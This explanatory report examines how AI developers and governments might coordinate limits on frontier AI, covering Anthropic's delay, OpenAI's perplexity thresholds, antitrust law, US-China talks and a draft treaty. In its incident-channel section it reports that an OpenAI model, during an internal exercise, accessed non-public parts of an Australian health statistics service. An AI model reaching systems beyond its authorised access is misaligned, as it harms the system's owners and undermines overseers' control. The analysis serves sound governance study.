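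Tech Trenches argues that outsiders can't confirm that the delay happened. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training run begin, and the company decides for itself when its security is good enough to continue. Meanwhile, it kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

The prospectus for Anthropic's share sale is better evidence than the essay. In it, Anthropic had already told investors on 26 October that it had chosen to delay pretraining a new model for more than a month. Investors can sue over a false statement in a prospectus. A company that had invented the delay would face this penalty and a truthful one would not, so the statement meets the condition for a believable signal described earlier. Tech Trenches accepts on these grounds that Anthropic probably did reschedule something. The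 prospectus still lets Anthropic choose when the delay ends.

Anthropic also adopted a rule that, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on safety, security and alignment is exempt. If such a model arrived every three months, the rule would keep the newest one out of capability research about 15% of the time. Amodei calls this an experiment and has suggested that the law require a much longer wait.

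The 14-day rule is harder to check than the delay, because an evaluator would have to judge the purpose of the research as well as its date. A project that teaches a model to find errors in its own code could make the model both safer and more capable. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei said an evaluator could judge such cases, but he didn't name anyone who would check the 14 days or publish a record of how staff used the model.

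Embedded evaluators could answer much of this criticism. A team with access to internal schedules and computing records could see whether a large training run had started early, and METR's publication rights would allow it to say so. Amodei called evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pacing. But rivals could rely on one another only if every leading company had evaluators with similar access who reported on the same questions. A shared evaluator could then tell each company whether the others had kept to the limit, without passing on their secrets, as the accounting firm Fides did for cartels.

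### OpenAI's proposal for a shared limit

On the day Amodei announced the delay, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far superintelligence can exceed human abilities. Their essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, would let the limits loosen as safety methods improve and people themselves become more capable, but would require a developer to show that it has adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, and asked every leading developer to commit to the same.

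Such a limit requires a way to measure capability. OpenAI favours perplexity, used alongside other tests. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, had argued for this a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026).

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads part of a document and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The tester takes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, then averages this over many tokens. The average is called the log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss, and a lower value means better predictions.

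Suppose a model gave the correct token a probability of 0.5 in one place and 0.125 in another. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69 and 2.08, which average 1.39. Perplexity is e raised to that average, which is 4. Overall, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens.

The table gives the levels Pachocki reported, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The third column converts each level into the equivalent constant probability on the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

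| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Equivalent probability | What OpenAI saw or expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to open problems in mathematics |
| Next expected window | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | New abilities of an unknown kind |

Small improvements in prediction have thus come with large changes in what the models can do. Pachocki concedes that it wasn't obvious beforehand which abilities would appear at which level, and that OpenAI may not be testing for the next ones. He also thinks a wave of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027. He therefore wants developers to agree on a level they will not pass until they can monitor AI behaviour better. One milestone might be a successor to today's practice of reading the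 reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

Pachocki lists several weaknesses of perplexity as a measure. Developers test on different material, so their scores aren't comparable, and OpenAI's figures come from tests on its internal code. Nobody knows the lowest score that any model could reach. Perplexity also doesn't capture improvements made after pretraining, such as teaching a model to reason in steps.

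That last weakness is serious because a limit based on perplexity alone would barely have registered one of the fastest periods of improvement in the technology's history. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) observes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Nearly all of the progress between them came from later training and reasoning.

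Limits on perplexity do have an advantage over limits on compute. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computation, and a better perplexity score would reveal such a gain in pretraining, but a count of chips would not. A METR employee who posts on X as Tenobrus made this point there in a personal capacity, while doubting that perplexity was exactly the right measure. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, called it a natural measure to track and build limits around. Google DeepMind researchers and Microsoft's head of AI were more doubtful, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. The Microsoft executive repeated the objection that different companies' scores can't be compared directly.

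A common test would make results comparable, but developers would then have reason to distort them. Although companies usually want their models to look as capable as possible, a company close to a shared limit would gain by making its model look less capable, for instance by arguing for test material unlike anything the model had learned from. Someone independent would have to choose the test and run it on the real model.

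Altman and Brockman did not say who that would be. Constantin notes that they also did not say where the first limit should be or what would happen to a company that passed it. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no report of another developer agreeing to Pachocki's plan, so it is so far an invitation to negotiate.

In making the invitation, OpenAI published its own scores, which gave competitors a clearer picture of its position. Pachocki acknowledged this as a real disadvantage. OpenAI's example may encourage others to publish their scores. But a rival that learns from the figures that it is only slightly behind could also decide to cut corners, as Armstrong and his co-authors warned.

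### Is it legal for rivals to slow down together?

Even if the companies agreed on a number, they might break the law by promising one another to stay below it. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade in the United States. Courts treat a deal between competitors to limit output as illegal almost automatically. Companies that make such a deal can owe their victims three times their losses, and their executives can go to prison. A pact to delay better AI models would look a lot like a cartel's agreement to sell less, since customers would wait longer for a better product and the companies would spend less on competing.

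Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust law. In 1978 an American engineering society told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety and held that only Congress could make that exception. Encouragement from officials may not help either. In a 1940 case about oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, the court said that tacit approval by government employees would not have given them immunity. A voluntary accord signed at the White House may therefore not protect AI companies that agree to slow down together.

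The law allows many other kinds of cooperation. A company can slow down on its own, as Anthropic did, and publicly invite others to follow. Competitors can jointly ask Congress for a law that would bind them all. They can usually develop safety standards together too, and a statute already reduces the damages that recognised standards bodies face if a court later finds a violation. The legal risk grows as cooperation moves from deciding how to test models to deciding when a company may train its next one.

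*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) shows how a scheme's design affects this risk. In the proposal, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities pauses work on it and alerts the others, who pause similar work until they have adequate safeguards. Developers could do this voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with one another, or all hire the same auditor and accept its rules. Alaga and Schuett name competition law as one of the main obstacles. The contract is the most exposed to it, because it is an explicit agreement between rivals to stop work.

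The remaining version avoids most of the difficulty by making the pause a legal requirement, because a company that obeys a regulator's order is not conspiring with its competitors. Congress could instead pass a narrow exemption for safety agreements, perhaps with a government official approving each one and checking that the companies did not also discuss prices. The Defense Production Act offers a precedent. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against competition claims. The US government used this power during the COVID-19 pandemic to let suppliers coordinate deliveries of medical equipment.

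An antitrust exemption is risky because it would let the companies decide together how fast their market develops, and they could use safety to justify holding back a newcomer or protecting their profits. An American exemption also wouldn't protect them from European or Chinese competition authorities, or require a developer in another country to join.

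## What have states agreed about AI so far?

Governments can make rules for developers in several countries at once, which companies can't do alone. But as of early December 2026, no international agreement limited how powerful an AI model anyone may train. Most of what states had agreed on either covered how people use AI or committed governments only to talk.

| Instrument | Who is in it | What it obliges them to do | Check on compliance | What follows a breach |
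|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe Framework Convention (2024) | More than a dozen signatories, including the EU, Britain and the United States, but not China | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when people use AI | Reports to a conference of the parties | Negotiation; no penalties |
| AI summit declarations (2023–2026) | A different group each time | Nothing binding | None | Nothing |
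| UN scientific panel and global dialogue (2025) | Open to all UN members | Nothing beyond discussion | None | Nothing |
| US-China statement on nuclear weapons (November 2024) | United States, China | Keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | None agreed | Nothing stated |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | United States, China | Meet, and warn each other of serious AI incidents | None agreed | Nothing stated |
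| Shenzhen understanding (November 2026) | United States, China | Keep humans involved in military decisions, by the American account | None agreed | Nothing stated |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | G20 members, if they accept it | Follow four "guardrails" | Undecided | Undecided |

### A treaty that stops short of training

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, drew up the first treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. States that join must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess the systems' risks, give people a way to complain when a system violates their rights, and consider banning uses they find incompatible with those rights.

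The convention's duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each state chooses whether to apply these duties or take "other appropriate measures" against the same risks. One government might pass a licensing law and another might issue little more than guidance, and it would be hard to show that the second had violated the convention.

The convention doesn't cover national defence, and states don't have to apply it to work that protects their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless developers test them in ways that could interfere with human rights. This last exemption is probably the most important for rivals in frontier AI, because training happens before release. Even a government that applied every rule to its own developers could let them train models of any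 size.

The convention opened for signature in September 2024 and was still not in force at the end of 2025. It takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. Each party will then have to report on its own conduct within two years of joining and periodically after that. The convention provides no inspectors. Outside trade and finance, the review of treaties by Hoffman and colleagues detected no benefit from this kind of oversight.

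### Summit declarations and UN forums

The first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, produced a declaration by 28 countries and the European Union. The United States and China both endorsed it, acknowledging that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Some practical results were separate from the declaration. For example, Quartz reported that a new American safety institute would collaborate with one that Britain had just announced.

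Different groups of states endorsed the statements from later summits. In Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks, but China did not sign. About 60 countries, including China, endorsed the Paris statement of February 2025, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. The United States and China again endorsed the same text in New Delhi in February 2026, when more than 80 countries backed a broad statement largely about access to AI and its economic benefits.

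These declarations gave officials a shared vocabulary, but they are weak evidence of any government's intentions, because one that planned to race its rivals to develop AI could have signed all of them without changing its plans.

The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence on AI each year without recommending policies. The dialogue is for governments, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither deals with military AI. When the assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States and Paraguay voted against.

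Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics, count the panel among new mechanisms that may turn out to be hollow. They also warn that rival systems led by the G7 and China could split technical standards. The panel could still help indirectly if a shared scientific assessment led both governments to take the harm from racing more seriously, which is one way out of the prisoner's dilemma in the RAND study. But the United States voted against the panel and may not accept its findings.

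### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping raised the subject of AI when they met in Woodside, California, in 2023, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss it. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see an American proposal to limit any capability as a trap. Daniel Remler, who took part for the State Department, doubts that the Chinese delegates were as indifferent to the risks as they claimed.

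Six months later, in Peru, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This commitment would still allow an AI system to analyse radar data or recommend a launch, as long as a person made the decision, so it is narrower than the Los Angeles Times's description of it as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. Both governments published the statement, so each can at least quote the other's words. However, neither government gave up anything it was known to want or gained a way to check the other's compliance.

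According to Sullivan, the incoming Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks. That changed in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments with its ability to break into computer systems. The reversal gives some support to Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), which argues that a crisis could make serious international agreements possible if governments have prepared for it.

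The United States and China held their first formal dialogue on AI under Donald Trump in September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that the dialogue was part of the two countries' trade consultations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired it, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN. After Trump and Xi met in Washington, the White House announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. It described both using Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence", which here means AI in general and not only systems far more capable than people. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the announcement did not make clear which incidents would justify using the channel.

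In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next round to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the plan mentioned neither subject. IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026) reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio said on the day of Bessent's speech that officials had talked at a technical level but had nothing to announce.

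Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent gave his account of their understanding on military AI in an interview the next day. UDN's *美中爭奪AI霸權仍達共識 川習同意重大軍事決策須有人類把關* quotes the interview at length. Bessent said that humans should be involved in any military decision made by AI, and also that AI should not operate autonomously in major military operations. These are different rules, because the second could leave minor operations to machines.

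Even the stricter rule is vague. In *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, Volný asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike. If a commander approved an operation in the morning and drones chose 200 targets that afternoon, the United States could say that a human had been involved and China could say that none had.

The Chinese account of the meeting is more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. Volný notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. There is no written text, so Bessent's account is the only detailed public version of the understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge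 of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

On 20 November, Trump also promised reporters that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. He did not say what they would contain or give a date for them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). During the same trip, he had said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reported.

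### Did the November round take place?

The White House had said the dialogue would meet again by November. The governments had still not announced a date as of 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). UDN reported that the two sides had settled on the 27th. Gilad Abiri described the round as upcoming in a 24 November article for the Chinese outlet Caixin.

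It is unconfirmed whether officials met on the 27th, and neither government appears to have published an account of such a meeting by early December. At the Shenzhen summit, the presidents talked for about an hour, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They also had trade and Iran to discuss, which would have left little time for methods of testing AI models. The US government could still argue that the summit met the deadline, because Bessent had said beforehand that it would advance the dialogue.

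### What an incident channel needs

In June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model accessed non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, OpenAI would have had to notice the intrusion and tell the US government before a warning could reach Beijing. US officials would have had to judge it serious enough to report, and someone would have had to write a message that explained the event without revealing too much.

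Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin write in the Slovenian newspaper Delo that the process could fail at the start, because no US federal law requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents. They note that some US states have such laws, but federal bills have stalled in Congress. The White House accord that six companies signed in September doesn't require them to notify a regulator either. Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a government task force, is developing ways to report incidents but has no regulatory powers.

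China's government has more authority over its companies, but Lee and Hedlin describe oversight as split among several agencies, some of which lack technical staff. Many of the best-qualified specialists work in private institutes that can't demand access to a company's models or records. China also has many open models, whose weights anyone can download. After releasing one, a developer knows much less about how people use or alter it, so a reporting duty on developers would miss many incidents.

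Officials also need a threshold for sending messages. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, told VOA that a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Australian case would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. Triolo's would give earlier warning, but it might produce so many messages that nobody treated them as urgent.

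A message must be believable as well as prompt. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Chinese officials discover an intrusion by American AI agents and think there is a 20% chance it was an accident. Washington then tells them it was. If American officials would say this after 90% of real accidents but also after 30% of deliberate attacks, the Chinese estimate should rise only to 43% (0.18 ÷ 0.42). If they would lie after just 5% of attacks, it should rise to 82%. A channel can therefore calm a crisis only if the recipient already has some reason to believe the sender. Warnings sent before the victim has noticed anything are more convincing, because an attacker would rarely want to reveal itself.

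Sending early warnings requires people who can quickly work out what happened. Triolo suggests that both countries assign technical staff to the channel, either in their existing safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. Lee and Hedlin put the American institute's annual budget at only $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. Melanie Sisson of Brookings thinks that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly, so someone must also have the authority to alert a president at any hour.

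Technical evidence would make a warning more convincing, but it could also reveal what a model can do or which security flaw it used. The recipient might then exploit the flaw elsewhere. Triolo thinks whether the channel survives will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Chan suggests starting with small exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

According to EconoTimes, public statements as of mid-November did not say who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. Until the two governments settle these points, the channel is mainly a promise to communicate.

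### Would the channel survive a quarrel?

The United States and China have had a similar arrangement for their armed forces since 1998, when they signed an agreement to hold regular talks on avoiding accidents at sea and in the air. The talks stopped in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed in April 2024 and have been held twice a year since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. Officers met in Shanghai during the week of the Shenzhen summit to discuss unsafe encounters and plan the next year's meetings.

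The two forces went about twenty months without these talks, during a period of high tension over Taiwan when a collision would have been especially dangerous. But the agreement survived, and the officers had an established format to return to. The AI dialogue is much younger and has no comparable routine.

The incident channel is also attached to trade talks, so China could easily respond to American export controls by suspending it. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected. The leaders still met, which is mildly encouraging. The channel may face a harder test if the two countries fail to extend their trade truce, which runs until 10 January 2027. They could make a suspension less likely by agreeing to keep the channel open even when other talks stop, and by having permanent technical staff run it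 instead of trade negotiators.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposed an agreement covering far more of the world. Britain chairs the G20, a group of the largest economies, in 2027, and he wants its members to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails:

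- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good, in science and medicine for example, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The second guardrail could create the national reporting duties that the US-China channel lacks. The third resembles the access Anthropic has given METR, except that a government could make that access compulsory.

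The first is much harder to define. A developer could satisfy a loose reading of it with monitoring software and an off switch. A strict reading would bar anyone from building a system without good evidence that people could control it, which might rule out some future models altogether. Britain's AI Security Institute says there is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control*.

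The institute is due to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026. Negotiations would continue through 2027, and leaders would adopt the compact in Manchester on 27 and 28 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Burnham admitted that the world could not wait that long to act.

Burnham has not said whether the compact would be a treaty or, like most G20 texts, a political commitment. He also has not said who would choose the independent experts, whether they could enter a company's data centres, or what a government would lose by ignoring the compact. These details would affect how far rivals could rely on it. For example, a promise to allow independent checks gives a competitor little reassurance if every government can appoint friendly experts and keep their findings secret.

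The other uncertainty is the G20's membership, because its leaders normally decide by consensus and the United States or China could block a demanding text or insist on a weak one. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, 2026) contrasts Burnham's position with that of Trump, who wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Trump later promised joint guardrails with Xi, which leaves some room for agreement, though a deal between two countries would not necessarily extend to the rest of the G20.

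Britain has also put the international agreement ahead of its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting lets Britain match its law to whatever the G20 decides. It also means British negotiators will ask other governments to accept duties that Britain has not yet imposed on developers at home.

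## What would a treaty limiting advanced AI require?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, has produced the most detailed draft of a treaty to limit how powerful AI may become. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, which they think could take decades.

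The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It would be dangerous for inspectors to wait and see whether a system met that definition, so the draft restricts the computation, chips and research a developer would need to build one. It treats any unauthorised AI development beyond its limits as an attempt at superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove what the developer intended.

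### How much training would stay legal?

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model older than the treaty | Banned |

Before a training run in the monitored band could start, the developer's government would have to report it and give officials access to the training code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site, would each have to approve the run in writing, so either could block a run in the other's country.

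The ceiling is well below the computing power leading developers already use to train models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the ceiling. Governments can't recall the many models whose weights people have already downloaded, so the draft lets people keep using them and limits only further training. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for a ceiling below existing levels, since it required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

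Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do than how much computation goes into it. But computation is easier to define and measure, and nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. OpenAI's proposed limit on perplexity has a similar weakness. Scher and colleagues also concede that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. They chose a low limit because they think one set too high would do far more harm than one set too low.

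The draft treaty limits each training run but does not specify whether successive runs on the same model count toward the same limit. A developer could train a model a hundred times at just under 10²² FLOP, reach almost 10²⁴ in total, and claim that no run had needed approval. Negotiators could close this gap by adding one sentence. Until they did, the draft's limits on chips would make training this way very slow.

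### Registering the world's AI chips

Scher and colleagues would exempt groups of chips from monitoring if their combined computing power did not exceed that of 16 H100s, an AI chip Nvidia introduced in 2022. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists own that many. Scher and colleagues chose the number to fit the training limits. In realistic but favourable conditions, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they need a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. At the same speed per chip, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass 10²⁴ in under three hours. Officials would therefore have to know both where large data centres were and what they were doing.

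Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to find every larger cluster of chips on its territory, move it into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction. Companies would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a bigger site and use it remotely.

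The 120-day deadline looks optimistic. Scher and colleagues expect governments to locate the largest data centres within weeks, but say moving smaller clusters could take longer because countries might first have to build space for them. They also expect clusters close to the 16-chip threshold to be hard to find.

Officials would track new chips from the factory onwards. Members could normally sell chips to one another, but countries outside the treaty usually could not buy them, which would give them a reason to join. The rules for chipmaking equipment would be stricter, because a chip is useful for only a few years, whereas a country that joined, built its own chip industry and then withdrew could supply itself for much longer. The United States and China would both have to approve every transfer of this equipment, even between members.

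### Why the draft would also restrict research

Limits on computation become less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to about a third each year. If that continued, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need 10²² in a little over four years. Anyone with 16 H100s could then train it in a week without permission. Progress can also be sudden. By the same estimate, the introduction of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, equaled about two years of ordinary progress.

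The draft therefore covers four kinds of research:

- better ways to train general-purpose AI
- ways to spread training across unmonitored sites
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international office would sort projects in these fields into "controlled" research, which governments would monitor, and "banned" research, which they would have to prevent. Members could not fund, teach or publish banned research. They could still develop AI for a particular purpose, such as discovering drugs or driving cars, as long as the work did not improve general abilities.

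Officials would struggle to apply that distinction. A team that trained a model to reason about proteins might find a method that improved every kind of reasoning. In a talk that FAR.AI summarised in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Scher acknowledged that it would be hard to verify which AI work is harmless. He and his co-authors hope the restrictions would do negligible damage outside AI. The limits on chip research make that unlikely, since some of the processes used to make AI chips are also used to make chips for phones.

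In the United States, the restrictions could also conflict with the constitutional right to free speech. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind AI models, though not the weights. They regard a system for classifying AI research as a classic "prior restraint", a government ban on speech before it is published. American courts rarely allow such bans. US law on nuclear weapons is a partial precedent, because it makes information about them secret from the moment someone discovers it, even in a private laboratory. In the best-known case under that law, the government sued in 1979 to stop a magazine from explaining the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on it.

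### Who would be in charge?

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, and it would act only when both agreed. A technical body would run inspections and propose rule changes, which either country could veto. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

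This design reflects where frontier AI development takes place, and each government would know that the other could not outvote it. But both would have to approve an inspection of a suspicious site, so China, for example, could block inspections on its own territory. The Soviet Union's Security Council veto gave it similar protection under the Biological Weapons Convention. To make up for this, Scher and colleagues rely partly on both countries' intelligence services, and would give both governments everything the technical body learned.

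The veto is also a problem for the training limits. If methods kept improving despite the research ban, the technical body would have to lower the ceiling to keep it equally strict, and either country could veto that. After two years at the past rate of improvement, an unchanged ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow models about as capable as ones that needed 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the treaty began.

A closely related text gives the United States and China less power. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create an International Superintelligence Agency open to all members. Its council would have 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for countries elected by the other members. A simple majority could order an inspection or change a threshold, so neither the United States nor China could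 block these decisions alone. Both countries would probably find these terms much harder to accept. The website describes the draft's numbers as guesses and says the people who wrote it are not well versed in international law.

### What would remain, and when would the halt end?

People could keep using today's AI systems, and factories could keep making chips to run them. The technical body could also allow larger training runs for uses it considered safe, such as medical technology. Scher and colleagues considered having the treaty require the destruction of all AI chips, which would force anyone who broke the agreement to rebuild an entire industry first. They rejected this because they thought monitoring could work and the chips were too useful to give up.

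The August 2025 treaty text would leave existing models in use, based on an assumption that may no longer hold. The text reported no clear sign that those models could do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence. It warned that if models could substantially automate AI research, a treaty would have to control how people used them as well as how developers trained new ones, which would require more intrusive checks. AI companies increasingly use their models in their own research. A government that signed the text today would leave those models in use and might need stronger checks than the text describes.

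The halt has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting it, including a research field with years of success on alignment problems, broad agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence, and strong protection against misuse. Governments might also want solutions to unemployment or the concentration of power. These conditions are vague enough that two governments could honestly disagree about whether researchers had met them. Since the council acts only by consensus, either the United States or China could then keep the halt in place for every country that stayed in the agreement.

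### Is a halt worth what it gives up?

A long halt could delay new medicines, scientific discoveries and economic growth. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan gives up some benefits of AI and the American lead. They reply that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and that governments tolerate nothing close to this level of risk in nuclear power or other industries.

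The strength of that reply depends on how large the danger is and how much a halt would reduce it. Suppose a halt cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 2%. That would save 640 million lives on average, counting only the roughly eight billion people now alive. If it cut the chance from 0.1% to 0.05%, it would save 4 million, fewer than die of cancer every year. Even a short delay to medical progress might then cause more deaths than the halt prevented.

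Some people who accept the danger think a shorter pause would be enough, because AI could soon do much of the alignment research. Scher and colleagues agree that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they doubt that early systems would be both capable enough to solve the problem and trustworthy enough to be assigned it. They add that governments could end a long halt early.

Critics also worry about the power the treaty would give governments to watch researchers and control computing. Scher and colleagues concede that an authoritarian government could abuse this power, but argue that superintelligence would give far more power to perhaps one to ten people. This comparison is most persuasive to people who expect superintelligence soon. People who think it is unlikely would see the treaty as adding surveillance to guard against a remote danger.

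"Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?", from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that other governments would have to monitor countries that refused to join and strictly enforce the ban. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States halted alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They think a US-Chinese deal without worldwide enforcement might gain a couple of years. They acknowledge that the political will for their plan does not exist, so they also describe a gradual route that starts with transparency and confidence-building measures.

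### A ban without thresholds

Andrea Miotti, the founder and chief executive of the campaign group ControlAI, made a simpler proposal in the magazine Persuasion in June 2026. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) calls on the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then seek an international agreement. Members would prevent anyone on their territory from developing superintelligence, and would use export controls, sanctions or shared intelligence to deter everyone else.

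The article sets no limit on computation and does not specify how many countries would have to join at the start. A short text is easier to support, and presidents and parliaments could endorse the aim before experts settled the numbers. But a developer could keep building stronger models while insisting that none was superintelligent, and the other parties would have no agreed way to prove otherwise. The blinding laser treaty of 1995 also bans a weapon by its purpose, but a laser designed to blind people is much easier to recognise in advance than a superintelligent model.

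*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) had earlier suggested filling this gap by banning the development of any AI system above an agreed level of computation. It also suggested talks on an international agency to enforce this cap. A political ban could therefore come first and a numerical cap later.

Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to the 2026 article, supports regulating advanced AI but disputes that today's systems are close to a sudden jump to runaway superintelligence. If progress is gradual, governments will have more chances to see danger coming and adjust their rules. Miotti gives another reason to act now. Even if AI improves gradually, better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could soon make dangerous projects too small to monitor.

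### Starting broad, as with the climate

Environmental treaties have often begun as framework conventions, in which countries agree on a general aim, regular meetings and exchanges of information. They negotiate binding limits later, in separate agreements called protocols. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer did not limit any chemical. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 then required countries to cut their use of the main gases destroying the ozone layer and restricted trade in those gases with countries that did not join.

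Climate negotiators were less successful. They agreed on a framework convention in 1992 and a protocol with binding targets for industrialised countries in 1997, but the protocol took effect only in 2005 and the United States never ratified it. Under the looser Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own emissions target, reports on its progress and submits a new target every five years, but faces no penalty for missing one.

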